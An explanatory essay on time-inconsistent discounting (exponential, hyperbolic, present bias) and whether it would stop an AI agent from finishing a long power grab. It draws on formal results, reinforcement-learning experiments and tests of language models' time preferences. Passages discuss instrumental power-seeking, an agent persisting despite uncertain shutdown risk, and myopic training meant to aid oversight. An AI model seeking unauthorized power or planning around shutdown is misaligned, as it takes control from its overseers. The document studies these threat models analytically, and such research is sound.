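# Time-inconsistent discounting and whether it stops AI agents from carrying out long plans to gain power

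## Discounting, changes of mind and long plans for power

Time-inconsistent discounting means that an agent weighs the same future outcomes differently as they draw nearer, so it may drop a plan it once preferred even though it has learned nothing new. Economists and psychologists have studied this in people and animals since the middle of the twentieth century. It matters for artificial intelligence because some researchers fear that an AI agent (a system that plans towards a goal and acts on its plans) might try to gain lasting, unauthorized control over resources or people. Such an attempt, called a *power grab* from here on, could take a long time and require large sacrifices before the agent gained anything. If the agent came to weigh those sacrifices and gains differently along the way, it might abandon the plan.

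### Three ways to discount

An agent discounts a future outcome when it gives that outcome less weight in a decision than it would give the same outcome now. A *discount function* specifies how much weight an outcome gets at each delay. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) reviews the experiments on discounting and the many functions that theorists have proposed, three of which matter here.

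*Exponential discounting* multiplies the weight by the same factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, for each further period of delay, so the weight at delay t is δᵗ. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1937. According to a later reappraisal, *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, his paper was mainly about how to measure utility and reached choice over time only as a by-product. Exponential discounting still became the standard form in economics. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, attribute its success to its convenience and quote Samuelson's own remark on the "arbitrariness" of his assumptions. They also give one case where it has a firmer basis. An agent that can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate i will treat X now and X(1 + i)ᵗ in t periods as equally good, which amounts to discounting money exponentially with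 δ = 1/(1 + i).

*Hyperbolic discounting* sets the weight at delay t to 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k makes the discounting steeper. The weight falls fast at first and slowly later. The psychologist George Ainslie argued for this shape from experiments on pigeons and then on people. Many of the people preferred $50 at once to $100 in six months but did not prefer $50 in three months to $100 in nine.

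*Present bias* modifies exponential discounting by multiplying every payoff after the present period by an extra factor β below 1, so the weight is 1 now and βδᵗ at any later date. The economist David Laibson brought this version into wide use in 1997 as a manageable approximation to hyperbolic discounting, and economists often call it quasi-hyperbolic discounting. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) instead multiplies the present payoff by a factor b greater than 1. When b = 1/β, the two versions rank all options the same way, because their weights differ only by a constant factor. The b version is useful for thinking about costs. If b = 2 and δ = 1, an hour of drudgery today counts as much as two hours tomorrow.

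With suitable numbers the three functions agree about a delay of one period and then part company.

| Delay in periods | Exponential (δ = 1/2) | Hyperbolic (k = 1) | Present bias (β = 1/2, δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.5 |

### A preference reversal, worked through

Miller and Yampolskiy give a small example with the hyperbolic weights in the table, 1/(1 + t), where t is the delay in days. On Tuesday an agent will choose between receiving 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, the 16 is one day away and worth 16 × 1/2 = 8 to the agent, while the 30 is two days away and worth 30 × 1/3 = 10. So on Monday the agent plans to wait for the 30.

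On Tuesday the 16 is available immediately and worth its full 16, while the 30 is one day off and worth 30 × 1/2 = 15, so the agent takes the 16. The sums and dates haven't changed, and the agent has learned nothing new overnight. This is a *preference reversal*, in which the agent prefers the larger, later reward when both are far off but switches to the smaller, sooner one when it is close.

The agent changes its mind because the ratio between the weights of neighbouring days changes as those days approach. It prefers to wait only if Wednesday carries more than 16/30, or about 0.53, of Tuesday's weight. On Monday, Wednesday's weight is 1/3 and Tuesday's is 1/2, a ratio of about 0.67, so the agent prefers to wait. By Tuesday the weights are 1/2 and 1, and the ratio of 0.5 is too low to justify waiting. A hyperbolic function discounts an extra day less heavily when the wait is already long.

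Exponential discounting cannot produce this reversal. Suppose an agent will choose between X on one day and Y on the day after. When it compares them n days before X is due, it weighs δⁿX against δⁿ⁺¹Y. Dividing both sides by δⁿ leaves X against δY, so the agent's preference doesn't depend on n. It is the same a year ahead, a day ahead and at the moment of choice, and the same cancellation works for any gap between the two dates. For example, take a choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. With δ = 1/2, the agent prefers the 16 both when it judges on Monday (8 against 7.5) and when it judges on Tuesday (16 against 15). With δ = 0.6, it prefers the 30 on both days.

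On Tuesday, all three agents in the table value the options at 16 and 15 and take the one worth 16. They differ only in what they wanted on Monday. The present-biased agent then valued the options at 8 and 15, so it planned to wait, and the hyperbolic agent also planned to wait. An observer therefore cannot detect time inconsistency from a single choice and has to compare how the agent ranks the same options at two different distances in time.

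Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, distinguished two reasons for the weight a person gives a future date. He may give extra weight to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason is as strong in January as in August. Or he may give the date little weight because it is far off, in which case its weight grows as it approaches. The two reasons are indistinguishable as long as theorists treat the present as fixed. But as time passes, weights that depend on distance change, so the person will generally start the plan that was best at the outset and later depart from it. Strotz proved that discounting at a constant rate is the exception. He also set aside ordinary changes of mind. His planner drops the plan even when every expectation about future tastes and means has come true.

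### Naive and sophisticated planners

An agent whose weights will shift may or may not know it. A *naive planner* expects its later selves (the same agent at later dates, with the weights it will have then) to follow its present plan. A *sophisticated planner* correctly predicts how its later selves will choose. Both are equally biased towards the present, but they have different beliefs about their future choices.

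*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) illustrates the naive case with a woman looking for somewhere to eat, who does not foresee that she will prefer to stop at a doughnut shop once she is close to it. On Monday, the naive planner in the example above expects to get 30 on Wednesday, and the sophisticated planner expects to get 16 on Tuesday. If neither can influence Tuesday's choice, both end up with 16. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* describes a similar two-period case in which both kinds of agent make the same poor choice for different reasons.

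The naive and sophisticated planners behave differently once they can act on Monday. Suppose someone offers each of them a guaranteed 27 on Wednesday if it gives up its choice on Tuesday. On Monday the offer is worth 27 × 1/3 = 9. The sophisticated planner accepts, since 9 is more than the 8 it would otherwise get. The naive planner declines because it is sure it will get 30, worth 10, without help. Strotz called giving up a later choice in this way precommitment, and he noted that someone who cannot do it may instead settle for the best plan that he will carry out.

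### Impatience is something else

An agent can be impatient or time-inconsistent without being both, though people often describe both failings as short-sightedness. Impatience means giving little weight to distant outcomes, whether or not the weights ever change.

An exponential agent with δ = 1/2 per year gives a payoff ten years away about a thousandth of its full weight, so it will seldom find a ten-year project worthwhile. The agent is very impatient, but its preferences are consistent over time. If it does find a project worthwhile, the passage of time alone will never give it a reason to abandon that project.

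A present-biased agent with β = 0.9 and δ = 1 gives any later payoff nine tenths of full weight, whether it comes tomorrow or in a century, which makes the agent far more patient than most people. But it can still change its mind. If it is offered 95 on Tuesday or 100 on Wednesday, then on Monday it values these at 85.5 and 90 and plans to wait. On Tuesday it values them at 95 and 90 and takes the 95. A bias this mild reverses a choice only when the payoffs are close. Strotz similarly conceded in a footnote that his inconsistent "spendthrift" may behave more conservatively than someone who plans consistently but discounts more steeply.

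The hyperbolic agent in the table falls in between. With periods of one year, it gives a payoff ten years away roughly ninety times the weight that the exponential agent does, although both give the same weight to a payoff one year away. Reversals and long horizons can go together. This combination is the interesting one for AI agents, because an agent that cares a great deal about the distant future but re-weighs it may begin a long plan and then stop, whereas an agent that does not care about the distant future has little reason to begin.

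### Why an agent might want power

Worries about AI power grabs usually rest on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that certain intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. An AI system might therefore seek power even if nobody built it to value power for its own sake. A system that wants to cure a disease and a system that wants to manufacture paperclips can both use money and computing power, and neither can do much towards its goal if someone switches it off.

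Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalises the idea. He models the agent as moving through a decision tree, a branching sequence of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. The agent has more power at points in the tree where it can reach a larger set of lotteries (probability distributions over the outcomes). To represent ignorance about what the agent wants, he draws its utility function at random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

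If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose the richer position. If the richer set also extends beyond the poorer one in every direction, as a stock of all-purpose resources might roughly allow, the agent chooses the richer position with probability 1. This is because the agent can then always improve on the best lottery in the poorer set by shifting a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

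Tarsney draws only modest conclusions, because most real choices add some options and remove others, and he proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of every agent of this kind. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly ideal mainly wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants the means to reach the few outcomes it values highly. His prediction is more definite when near-absolute power is within reach. Most such agents would then be tempted to seek it, unless they expect to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it.

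Tarsney makes the standard assumption that his agents are certain that their utilities will not change and that they will maximise expected utility at every later choice. A sophisticated planner with shifting weights lacks that certainty, while a naive one has it but is mistaken. The theorems can therefore help explain why an agent would start seeking power, but they assume that it will keep wanting what it wanted at the start.

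Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that the argument gets even that far. He argues that even if power would help an agent reach its goals, it does not follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would serve many of his own goals, he observes, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He directs much of his criticism at a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Their agents discount exponentially, with a constant factor γ that corresponds to δ. The theorem shows that, for any γ below 1, keeping options open tends to be optimal under most ways of shuffling rewards among states. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents will also gather resources at the expense of others, and they limit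 this conjecture to very patient agents, with γ close to 1. Thorstad replies that counting shuffled reward functions reveals little about the values that training will instil. He adds that if such counts did govern behaviour, designers could prevent harmful behaviour by giving an agent a large network of harmless states to move through.

These objections count against the claim that agents seek power by default. They leave open what would happen if an agent did want power, and time inconsistency matters only in that case.

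Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, lists other conditions such an agent would have to meet. Two of them correspond closely to the distinction between impatience and inconsistency. The first is an "adequate time horizon", which means that the agent cares about consequences far enough ahead to have time to both acquire power and use it. A system that has ten minutes to finish a coding task gains nothing from extra computing power that would take an hour to steal. The second is "adequate execution coherence", which means that the agent carries out the plan it chose instead of abandoning it for other priorities. Carlsmith expects developers to aim for coherence anyway, because an assistant that can't stick to a week-long project is less useful. He is less sure about the time horizon, because many useful tasks are short, though some, such as helping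 a company grow over five years, require a long one.

### The argument in premises

Impatience can keep an agent from meeting the horizon condition, while time inconsistency can undermine its coherence, even if the agent sincerely wants power and has already started on the plan. Suppose a present-biased agent with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 is considering a step that loses it 10 units of utility on the day it takes the step and gains it 15 the day after. On any earlier day, the agent discounts both amounts by half, so it values the step at 1/2 × (15 − 10) = 2.5 and plans to take it. When the day comes, the agent discounts only the gain, so it values the step at 7.5 − 10 = −2.5 and no longer wants to take it.

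The claim under test extends this from one step to a whole power grab:

1. A power grab imposes costs on the agent along the way and pays off only at the end, if the agent completes it.
2. If the agent discounts time-inconsistently, its later selves will re-weigh those costs against that payoff, and at some point one of them will rank carrying on below giving up.
3. A later self that ranks carrying on below giving up will give up.
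4. Therefore an agent that discounts time-inconsistently will not complete a power grab.

Miller and Yampolskiy claim only that an agent with time-inconsistent preferences "cannot automatically trust its future self" to carry out the plan that now seems best. The argument above requires a stronger claim, that the future self will abandon the plan.

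## How an AI agent could come to re-weigh the future

The argument assumes an agent whose weights on future outcomes change over time. Miller and Yampolskiy think an AI system will "almost certainly" re-weigh outcomes in this way if its goals emerge unpredictably from its code, because most ways of discounting are time-inconsistent. Judging that claim requires knowing exactly which agents are inconsistent and roughly how much inconsistency would disrupt a plan.

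### The test for consistency

Strotz's result covers agents whose weights depend only on delay. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, dropped that restriction. Their agent acts in steps, and at each step it may use a new list of weights for the dates still ahead. They proved that such an agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if each later list is a rescaling of the first. For example, if the agent gives dates 5, 6 and 7 the weights 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 at step 1, it can halve them to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05 at step 5 and still keep to its plans. If it instead changes them to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, it will abandon its earlier plan in some environments.

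Half of the proof is immediate, since multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking of plans as it was. For the other half, suppose that the later list is not a rescaling. Then the ratio between the weights of some two dates has changed, and a suitable pair of rewards will fall between the old ratio and the new one. In the example, offer the agent 10 on date 6 or 30 on date 7. With the original weights it values these at 4 and 3 and plans to take the 10. With the weights 0.4 and 0.2 it values them at 4 and 6 and takes the 30. (This agent has become more patient, which is just as inconsistent as becoming less so.)

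If weights again depend only on delay, the theorem implies exponential discounting. Let f(n) be the weight of an outcome n steps away. An outcome n + 1 steps away has weight f(n + 1) now and will have weight f(n) at the next step. By the theorem, the new weights must be a constant multiple of the old ones, so f(n) = α × f(n + 1) for every n, with the same α. Each weight is therefore the previous one multiplied by 1/α, which is exponential discounting with δ = 1/α. Any other rule that depends only on delay will produce a reversal somewhere.

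The hyperbolic agent therefore reverses its choice because it restarts the discount curve each morning with the new day as the origin, not because of the curve's shape. An agent can discount hyperbolically from a fixed starting date and never change its mind. If the agent choosing between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday had kept Monday's weights, it would still have waited.

An agent can grow more patient with age and still be time-consistent. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) considers weights that depend on the date, such as 1/(t(t + 1)) for step t. At step 10, half of the remaining weight lies in the next 10 steps, and at step 100 it lies in the next 100, so the agent looks further ahead the longer it lives. But step 101 carries about 98% of the weight of step 100 whether the agent compares them at step 10 or at step 100, so it has no reason to revise its plans.

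### Looking two steps ahead

Many planning programs look only a fixed number of steps ahead, because searching further takes more computation. This window moves forward with each step, so whether a reward counts depends on how far away it is from the present. Lattimore and Hutter use this kind of discounting to show how badly a time-inconsistent agent can do.

Their agent can collect a single reward at any step it chooses. The reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on, always growing but never reaching 1. The agent gives full weight to the present step and the next one, and no weight to anything later. At step 1 it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and decides to wait, intending to collect at step 2. At step 2 it compares 2/3 now with 3/4 at the next step, so it waits again. It makes the same decision at every later step, always intending to collect at the next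 one, and so never collects the reward.

By the theorem, the agent's discounting is time-inconsistent because it gives step 3 no weight at step 1 and full weight at step 2, and multiplying 0 by a constant can't give 1.

An exponential agent in the same position eventually stops waiting. With δ = 0.9, its values at step 1 for collecting at steps 1 to 4 are 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583, so it plans to collect at step 3. At step 3, it prefers 0.75 immediately to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for waiting another step, so it collects. An agent that cares equally about every step up to step 10, and not at all about anything afterwards, also stops waiting. It plans to collect 10/11 at step 10, and does so because it places no value on collecting later. The number of remaining steps it cares about falls from ten to one, but the weight it gives each date never changes.

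An AI agent that cares about results up to a fixed deadline, such as the end of the month, is time-consistent, however little it cares about the month after. But an agent that always cares about the next thirty days is inconsistent, because its window moves as time passes. Lattimore and Hutter point out that the designer of an agent with a fixed deadline has to know the agent's lifetime in advance. They also observe that game-playing programs with moving windows seldom behave as absurdly as their example, presumably because few strategic games offer a reward that keeps improving while the player waits.

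### How much a small inconsistency can cost

Almost any physical system will depart slightly from perfect consistency, if only through rounding errors, so we can learn little from the theorem alone about whether an agent will keep to a plan. Lattimore and Hutter therefore also bound the loss from inconsistency. They measure this loss as regret, which is the value of the best plan minus the value of what the agent will do, both judged by the weights it had at the start.

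To compare two lists of weights, they add up the absolute differences over all the dates still ahead. Call this total D(j, k) for the lists that the agent uses at steps j and k. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

regret ≤ ε + D(1, T) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(T − 1, T),

where T is the step by which no more than ε of the best plan's value is still to come. Small changes in the weights cause small losses, provided that their sum is small too. The agent may still drop a plan, but only for something that its first self considered nearly as good. If the first self valued the plan at 0.5 more than anything else on offer, the changes would have to add up to at least about 0.5 before a later self could throw it away.

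An agent that strongly prefers the power grab at the start will lose that preference only if the way it weighs the future shifts by a correspondingly large amount. This is a serious problem for the argument's second premise, which treats any inconsistency as enough to end a power grab.

But the sum runs over every step, so small shifts can add up more over a long plan. For a present-biased agent with b = 1.01 and δ = 1, only one date changes weight from one step to the next, by 0.01. Over ten steps, the bound limits the loss to about 0.1. Over a thousand steps, it allows a loss of about 10, so it no longer guarantees that the agent will secure a single payoff of 1 at the end.

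Lattimore and Hutter show that some agents come very close to this upper bound. The agent in their example gives equal weight to every future step and none to the present one. It could start collecting rewards at the next step and continue until the end. But waiting one more step would make the rewards very slightly larger, and the agent sees no loss in waiting because the step it gives up is the present one. It therefore keeps waiting until only one rewarding step remains. In a task of about a hundred steps, each shift in the agent's weighting changes the weight of a single step, yet the agent ends with roughly a hundredth of the value it could have had.

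### Inconsistent agents in practice

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested several discount functions on a simulated agent that knew exactly how its small world worked. At each of 200 steps, the agent could take a reward of 4. If it gave this up for six steps in a row, it received 1,000 on the sixth. It chose its actions by Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of plans by sampling many sequences of actions. Under exponential and hyperbolic discounting, these sequences were up to ten steps long. Always pursuing the large reward earned 33,000 in total, compared with 792 for always taking the small one.

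Lamont and colleagues counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned one step earlier. Exponential discounting produced no inconsistent actions at any setting. They then tried eleven hyperbolic settings, with κ (the k of the hyperbolic formula) running from 1.0 to 3.0, and found inconsistency only at κ = 1.8, where all 200 actions were inconsistent. At every step the agent planned to take the reward of 4 once more and then begin the six steps towards the reward of 1,000, but it never began them and earned 792.

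That is a clear case of endless postponement, but one setting in eleven is poor evidence of how rare such cases are. The paper reports that the agent became far-sighted when κ rose above 1.8, although in its own formula a higher κ means steeper discounting. The formula also does not predict postponement at κ = 1.8. Starting at once is worth 1,000/(1 + 5 × 1.8) = 100 to the agent, while taking the 4 first and starting one step later is worth 4 + 1,000/(1 + 6 × 1.8), or about 89. By the same arithmetic, the agent should start at once at all eleven settings and should postpone forever only when κ exceeds roughly 8. The simulation probably used weights other than the published ones.

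Another run illustrates Hutter's point about growing patience. Lamont and colleagues weighted the agent's rewards by t^(−1.01), with the weights fixed to dates. For about 100 steps the agent took only the small reward, then it began to alternate between the two, and towards the end it always pursued the large one. Its behaviour changed completely without any inconsistent action, though an observer might well have concluded that it had changed its mind.

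Larger learning systems have used hyperbolic discounting too. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (William Fedus and colleagues, 2019) brought it into deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards which actions to take. The method relies on the fact that a hyperbolic curve is a weighted average of exponential ones. The network learns the value of each action under several exponential discount factors, and the agent combines these values into a hyperbolic one. The agent uses the same proportions at every step, so it restarts the hyperbola from the present each time, like the agent that reversed its choice on Tuesday.

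Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, corrected this by changing the proportions as the game goes on, so that the agent keeps judging outcomes by the weights it had at the start. They compared the corrected agent with the inconsistent one on 50 Atari video games, training each agent three times per game. The corrected agent scored higher in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18%. However, only the corrected agent received the current time step as an input, which gave it an unfair advantage. When they gave the inconsistent agent that input too, the corrected agent scored higher in 33 games and the median improvement fell to 8%.

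Even in the fairer comparison, the agents differ in patience as well as consistency. At the setting used, the inconsistent agent always gives the next step about 95% of the weight of the present one. The corrected agent starts at the same figure but reaches about 99% after a hundred steps, because by then it is on a flatter part of the discount curve. Patience is an advantage in games that reward total score. Moghimi and colleagues also ran a patient agent, which acted only on the largest of its discount factors, and the corrected agent beat it in 36 games. But the patient agent did not receive the time step as an input, which may explain some of the corrected agent's lead.

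The Atari results suggest that inconsistency does not have to severely impair an agent. Once the inconsistent agent received the time step, it did at least as well as the corrected one in the other 17 games. If inconsistency reliably made agents abandon their plans, the corrected agent would probably have done better by comparison. However, few of these games require a long sacrifice for a single payoff at the end.

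Moghimi and colleagues also had their corrected agent save for two financial goals, the later one worth twice as much. Over 30 periods, it bought the earlier goal in 44% of runs with hyperbolic discounting, against 28% with exponential discounting at δ = 0.99. The agent kept its original weights throughout, so the difference reflects impatience, although the researchers describe it as capturing preference reversals. At the start, the later goal's discount weight was 70% of the earlier goal's under hyperbolic discounting and 86% under exponential discounting.

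### Uncertainty about being cut off

An agent might discount future rewards because it may not survive to receive them. Lattimore and Hutter mention this as a justification for exponential discounting. If the agent has a known, constant chance of dying at each step and cares about nothing after its death, it weighs each reward by the chance of surviving until the reward arrives. That chance shrinks by the same factor with each step of delay.

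Peter Sozou (1998), whom Miller and Yampolskiy cite on the origins of hyperbolic discounting in people, considered what happens if the risk is constant but unknown. The result follows from the same averaging that Fedus and colleagues used to build a hyperbola. Suppose an agent has the same chance γ of surviving each day and considers every value of γ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Its chance of surviving t days is the average of γᵗ over those values, which is 1/(1 + t), the hyperbolic function with k = 1.

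The agent's discount curve is hyperbolic because long survival is evidence of a low risk of shutdown. If the agent is still running in a month, the risk was probably small, so delaying a reward by one more day at that point reduces the reward's value only slightly.

Such an agent does not reverse its choices, because it updates its beliefs as it survives. On Monday, it gives itself a 1/2 chance of reaching Tuesday and a 1/3 chance of reaching Wednesday. These are the hyperbolic agent's weights, so when offered the same choice of 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday, it too plans to wait. If it is still running on Tuesday, its survival makes the high values of γ more likely, and its chance of reaching Wednesday is now (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. The 30 is then worth 20 to it, so it waits. It would take the 16 only if it ignored the evidence of its own survival and began Tuesday with Monday's beliefs, which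 give it a 1/2 chance of surviving the next day and make the 30 worth only 15.

An AI agent that might be shut down at any time, and does not know how likely this is, would show a hyperbolic pattern if a researcher asked it on a single day to choose between rewards at different delays. Yet it would become more persistent as its plan went on. It would put its chance of lasting one more day at 1/2 at the outset and at 11/12 after surviving ten days, so it would have less and less reason to grab an early reward. A researcher who saw only the hyperbolic pattern might wrongly infer that the agent would abandon long plans. The agent might still give up if it learned that a shutdown was coming, but it would then be responding to new information about the world.

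### Would emergent goals be inconsistent?

Miller and Yampolskiy write that an advanced AI system's preferences might emerge unpredictably, come from human preferences, or be chosen deliberately by its programmers. Their claim that the system will almost certainly be inconsistent is about preferences that emerge unpredictably, and the only support they give for it is that most discount functions are inconsistent.

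Nearly all possible discount functions are time-inconsistent. Under Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, an agent can start with any list of weights, but it is consistent only if every later list is an exact multiple of the first. An agent is therefore unlikely to be perfectly consistent by accident. The regret bound makes this much less important, because lists that miss by a tiny margin also count as inconsistent, yet they do almost no harm over a plan of moderate length. An agent only needs to be close to consistent.

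Counting discount functions is also a weak way to predict what training will produce, because developers do not pick a discount function at random. Thorstad made the same complaint about counting reward functions to predict power-seeking. Standard reinforcement learning discounts exponentially, as Moghimi and colleagues note, and a common alternative is to add up the rewards over an episode of fixed length. Both methods are time-consistent. Training on total score would also tend to remove any inconsistency that lowers the agent's score, such as one that makes it postpone endlessly.

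This defence of consistency has a weakness, because a trained system need not adopt the discount rule used in its training. That rule is a setting of the learning algorithm that determines how strongly a later reward reinforces an earlier action. Suppose a system learns from hour-long tasks. Training will shape how it trades off one minute against the next, but will never test how it weighs next year against the year after. Agents with very different weights for those years could behave identically in every training task and earn identical rewards.

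A power grab that takes months would fall in this untested range. Miller and Yampolskiy's claim is most plausible there, since training would not have corrected an inconsistency that never affected a score. But the lack of correction does not show that inconsistency will appear. A system might learn to want a task finished without caring when, and so give all dates the same weight. Or it might pick up people's discounting habits from their writing, as the second of Miller and Yampolskiy's routes suggests. Tests on existing language models are a better guide to which will happen than the number of possible discount functions.

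### Deliberately short-sighted training

Some safety researchers want to make AI agents short-sighted. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one way to do this in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task reinforces the earlier steps that led to it, so an agent can learn a sequence of harmless-looking steps that ends in something its overseers would reject. MONA instead reinforces each step based only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval of that step.

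If the agent adopts this outlook, it becomes extremely impatient, giving the present step full weight and all later steps none. This is a moving window one step long, and it fails Lattimore and Hutter's test because tomorrow's weight will jump from 0 to 1. The failure has no practical effect, since today's agent is indifferent to what happens tomorrow and so makes no plan for tomorrow that it could then abandon. Reversals begin with a window of two steps, as in the example of the agent that always meant to collect next time. Lengthening the window to make the agent more useful would therefore replace pure impatience with a mixture of impatience and inconsistency, unless the window ended on a fixed date.

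A one-step agent has no reason to start a power grab whose benefits come later, whereas an agent with a longer moving window might start one and then fail to finish it. However, a MONA agent can still take part in a long project if its overseer approves of each step. The overseer then supplies the foresight and persistence, and can withhold approval when a step appears to serve some other end.

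## What tests of language models' time preferences show

Most current AI agents run on large language models, which are trained to predict human writing and then to follow instructions. Researchers test these models' time preferences much as psychologists test people's, by asking them to choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. The answers can indicate how steeply a model discounts and whether it has picked up human discounting habits, but they are weaker evidence about whether an agent would abandon a plan partway through.

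### A hyperbolic curve from GPT-4o

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and a multiple of it after a delay. The multiples ran from 0.5 to 30 and the delays from 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that the model treated as equal to $1,000 now. If that sum was $2,000 for a one-year delay, for example, the model gave a payoff one year away a weight of 1/2.

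Long delays help show whether a model discounts exponentially or hyperbolically. Suppose a model needs $2,000 in a year to give up $1,000 now. If it discounts exponentially, the sum it needs will double with each further year and reach $32,000 for a five-year wait. If it discounts hyperbolically, the sum will rise by $1,000 a year and reach only $6,000. The answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o lay close to a hyperbola and far from the best-fitting exponential curve. As models increased in scale, the hyperbola fitted their answers better and the exponential curve fitted them worse.

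This supports Miller and Yampolskiy's suggestion that an AI system might take its preferences from people, who also tend to discount hyperbolically. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend in a broader set of questions. Six of these concerned preferences, and most people answer them in ways that violate standard economic theory. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three and the older Claude 2 to one. But on ten questions about beliefs, the stronger models gave more correct answers, with Gemini 1.5 Pro getting all ten right and Gemini 1.0 Pro only two. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human, though they did not test this. If they are right, we shouldn't expect hyperbolic discounting to disappear just because models get better at reasoning.

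Mazeika and colleagues' main analysis excludes any model whose answers produced no consistent discount curve, so the trend they report describes only the more consistent models. They also infer from the hyperbolic shape of the curve that larger models care considerably about the future, which the shape alone does not establish. For example, a hyperbolic agent with k = 1 per day gives a payoff one year away 1/366 of the weight it gives an immediate one.

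### How patient are the models?

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) estimated k with a 27-question survey that psychologists use on people. Each question offers a choice between a sum today and a larger one later. They gave the survey to Claude, Gemini and two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Every model's estimated k was below 0.005 per day. The weights in the last column equal 1/(1 + 365k).

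| Who answered | k per day | Weight of a payoff one year away |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.52 |
| People in a control group | 0.013 | 0.17 |
| People dependent on heroin | 0.025 | 0.10 |

On these figures, the models give a reward a year away at least three times the weight that people do. The one-year weights are extrapolations, because the longest delay in the questionnaire is about six months. The scoring also assumes hyperbolic discounting, so the low values of k cannot confirm that the models discount this way.

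If they do, and if they restart the curve each day, a low k will limit their reversals without preventing them. With k = 0.0016, tomorrow has 99.8% of today's weight, so a one-day wait can reverse only a choice between almost equal payoffs. A longer wait can reverse a choice between payoffs that differ more. Suppose an agent will choose between 80 at one date and 100 a year later. Ten years ahead, the later date has 92% of the earlier date's weight, so the agent plans to wait for the 100. When the 80 becomes available, the 100 is worth only 63 to the agent, so the agent takes the 80.

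Rios-Sialer and colleagues also measured k by raising the later sum to as much as twenty times the immediate one and finding the point at which the model switched to the later sum. For Qwen3-4B, these switch points implied a median k of 0.018 and a mean of 0.076, whereas the questionnaire had given 0.0025. The model therefore looked much more patient than people on the questionnaire but less patient than people when k was measured from switch points. Qwen3-8B had a switch point on only 8 of the 27 questions. An agent with a stable discount function should give roughly the same k with either method, so the low values in the table may be due in large part to the questionnaire.

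Step-by-step reasoning had opposite effects on the two Qwen models. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning first, the number of questions with a switch point fell from 26 to 10, because it often chose the immediate money however large the later sum was. It turned down $620 in a week for $31 today, which implies a k above 2.7 per day. With Qwen3-8B, the number rose from 8 to 12. The "paradoxical patience" that Rios-Sialer and colleagues report in the larger model appeared when the prompt told it to answer as a heroin user. In that role, Qwen3-8B chose the later sum on 22 of the 27 questions, often with remarks about recovery, and once chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately. Without the role, its mean k was about the same with reasoning (0.086) as without (0.084), so the result is weak evidence that reasoning makes larger models patient.

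The written reasoning did not always match the choice. Qwen3-4B once wrote reasons for taking $14 today and then chose the later sum. The researchers call the smaller model's tendency to choose immediate money "present bias". But every question included the option of money today, so the test cannot distinguish an extra factor β from ordinary impatience.

### Erratic answers

An agent that discounts the future should demand a larger premium for a longer wait. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested this on open models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They varied the delay, from one week to about six months, and the percentage by which the later sum exceeded the sooner one, and recorded how often each model chose to wait.

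Most models showed no orderly trade-off between delay and premium. For Qwen3-4B, the fitted premium shrank as the delay grew. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception and required a larger premium for longer delays. Reasoning before answering did not reliably make models' choices about time more consistent, though it did improve consistency in other parts of the study, such as whether a model that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C.

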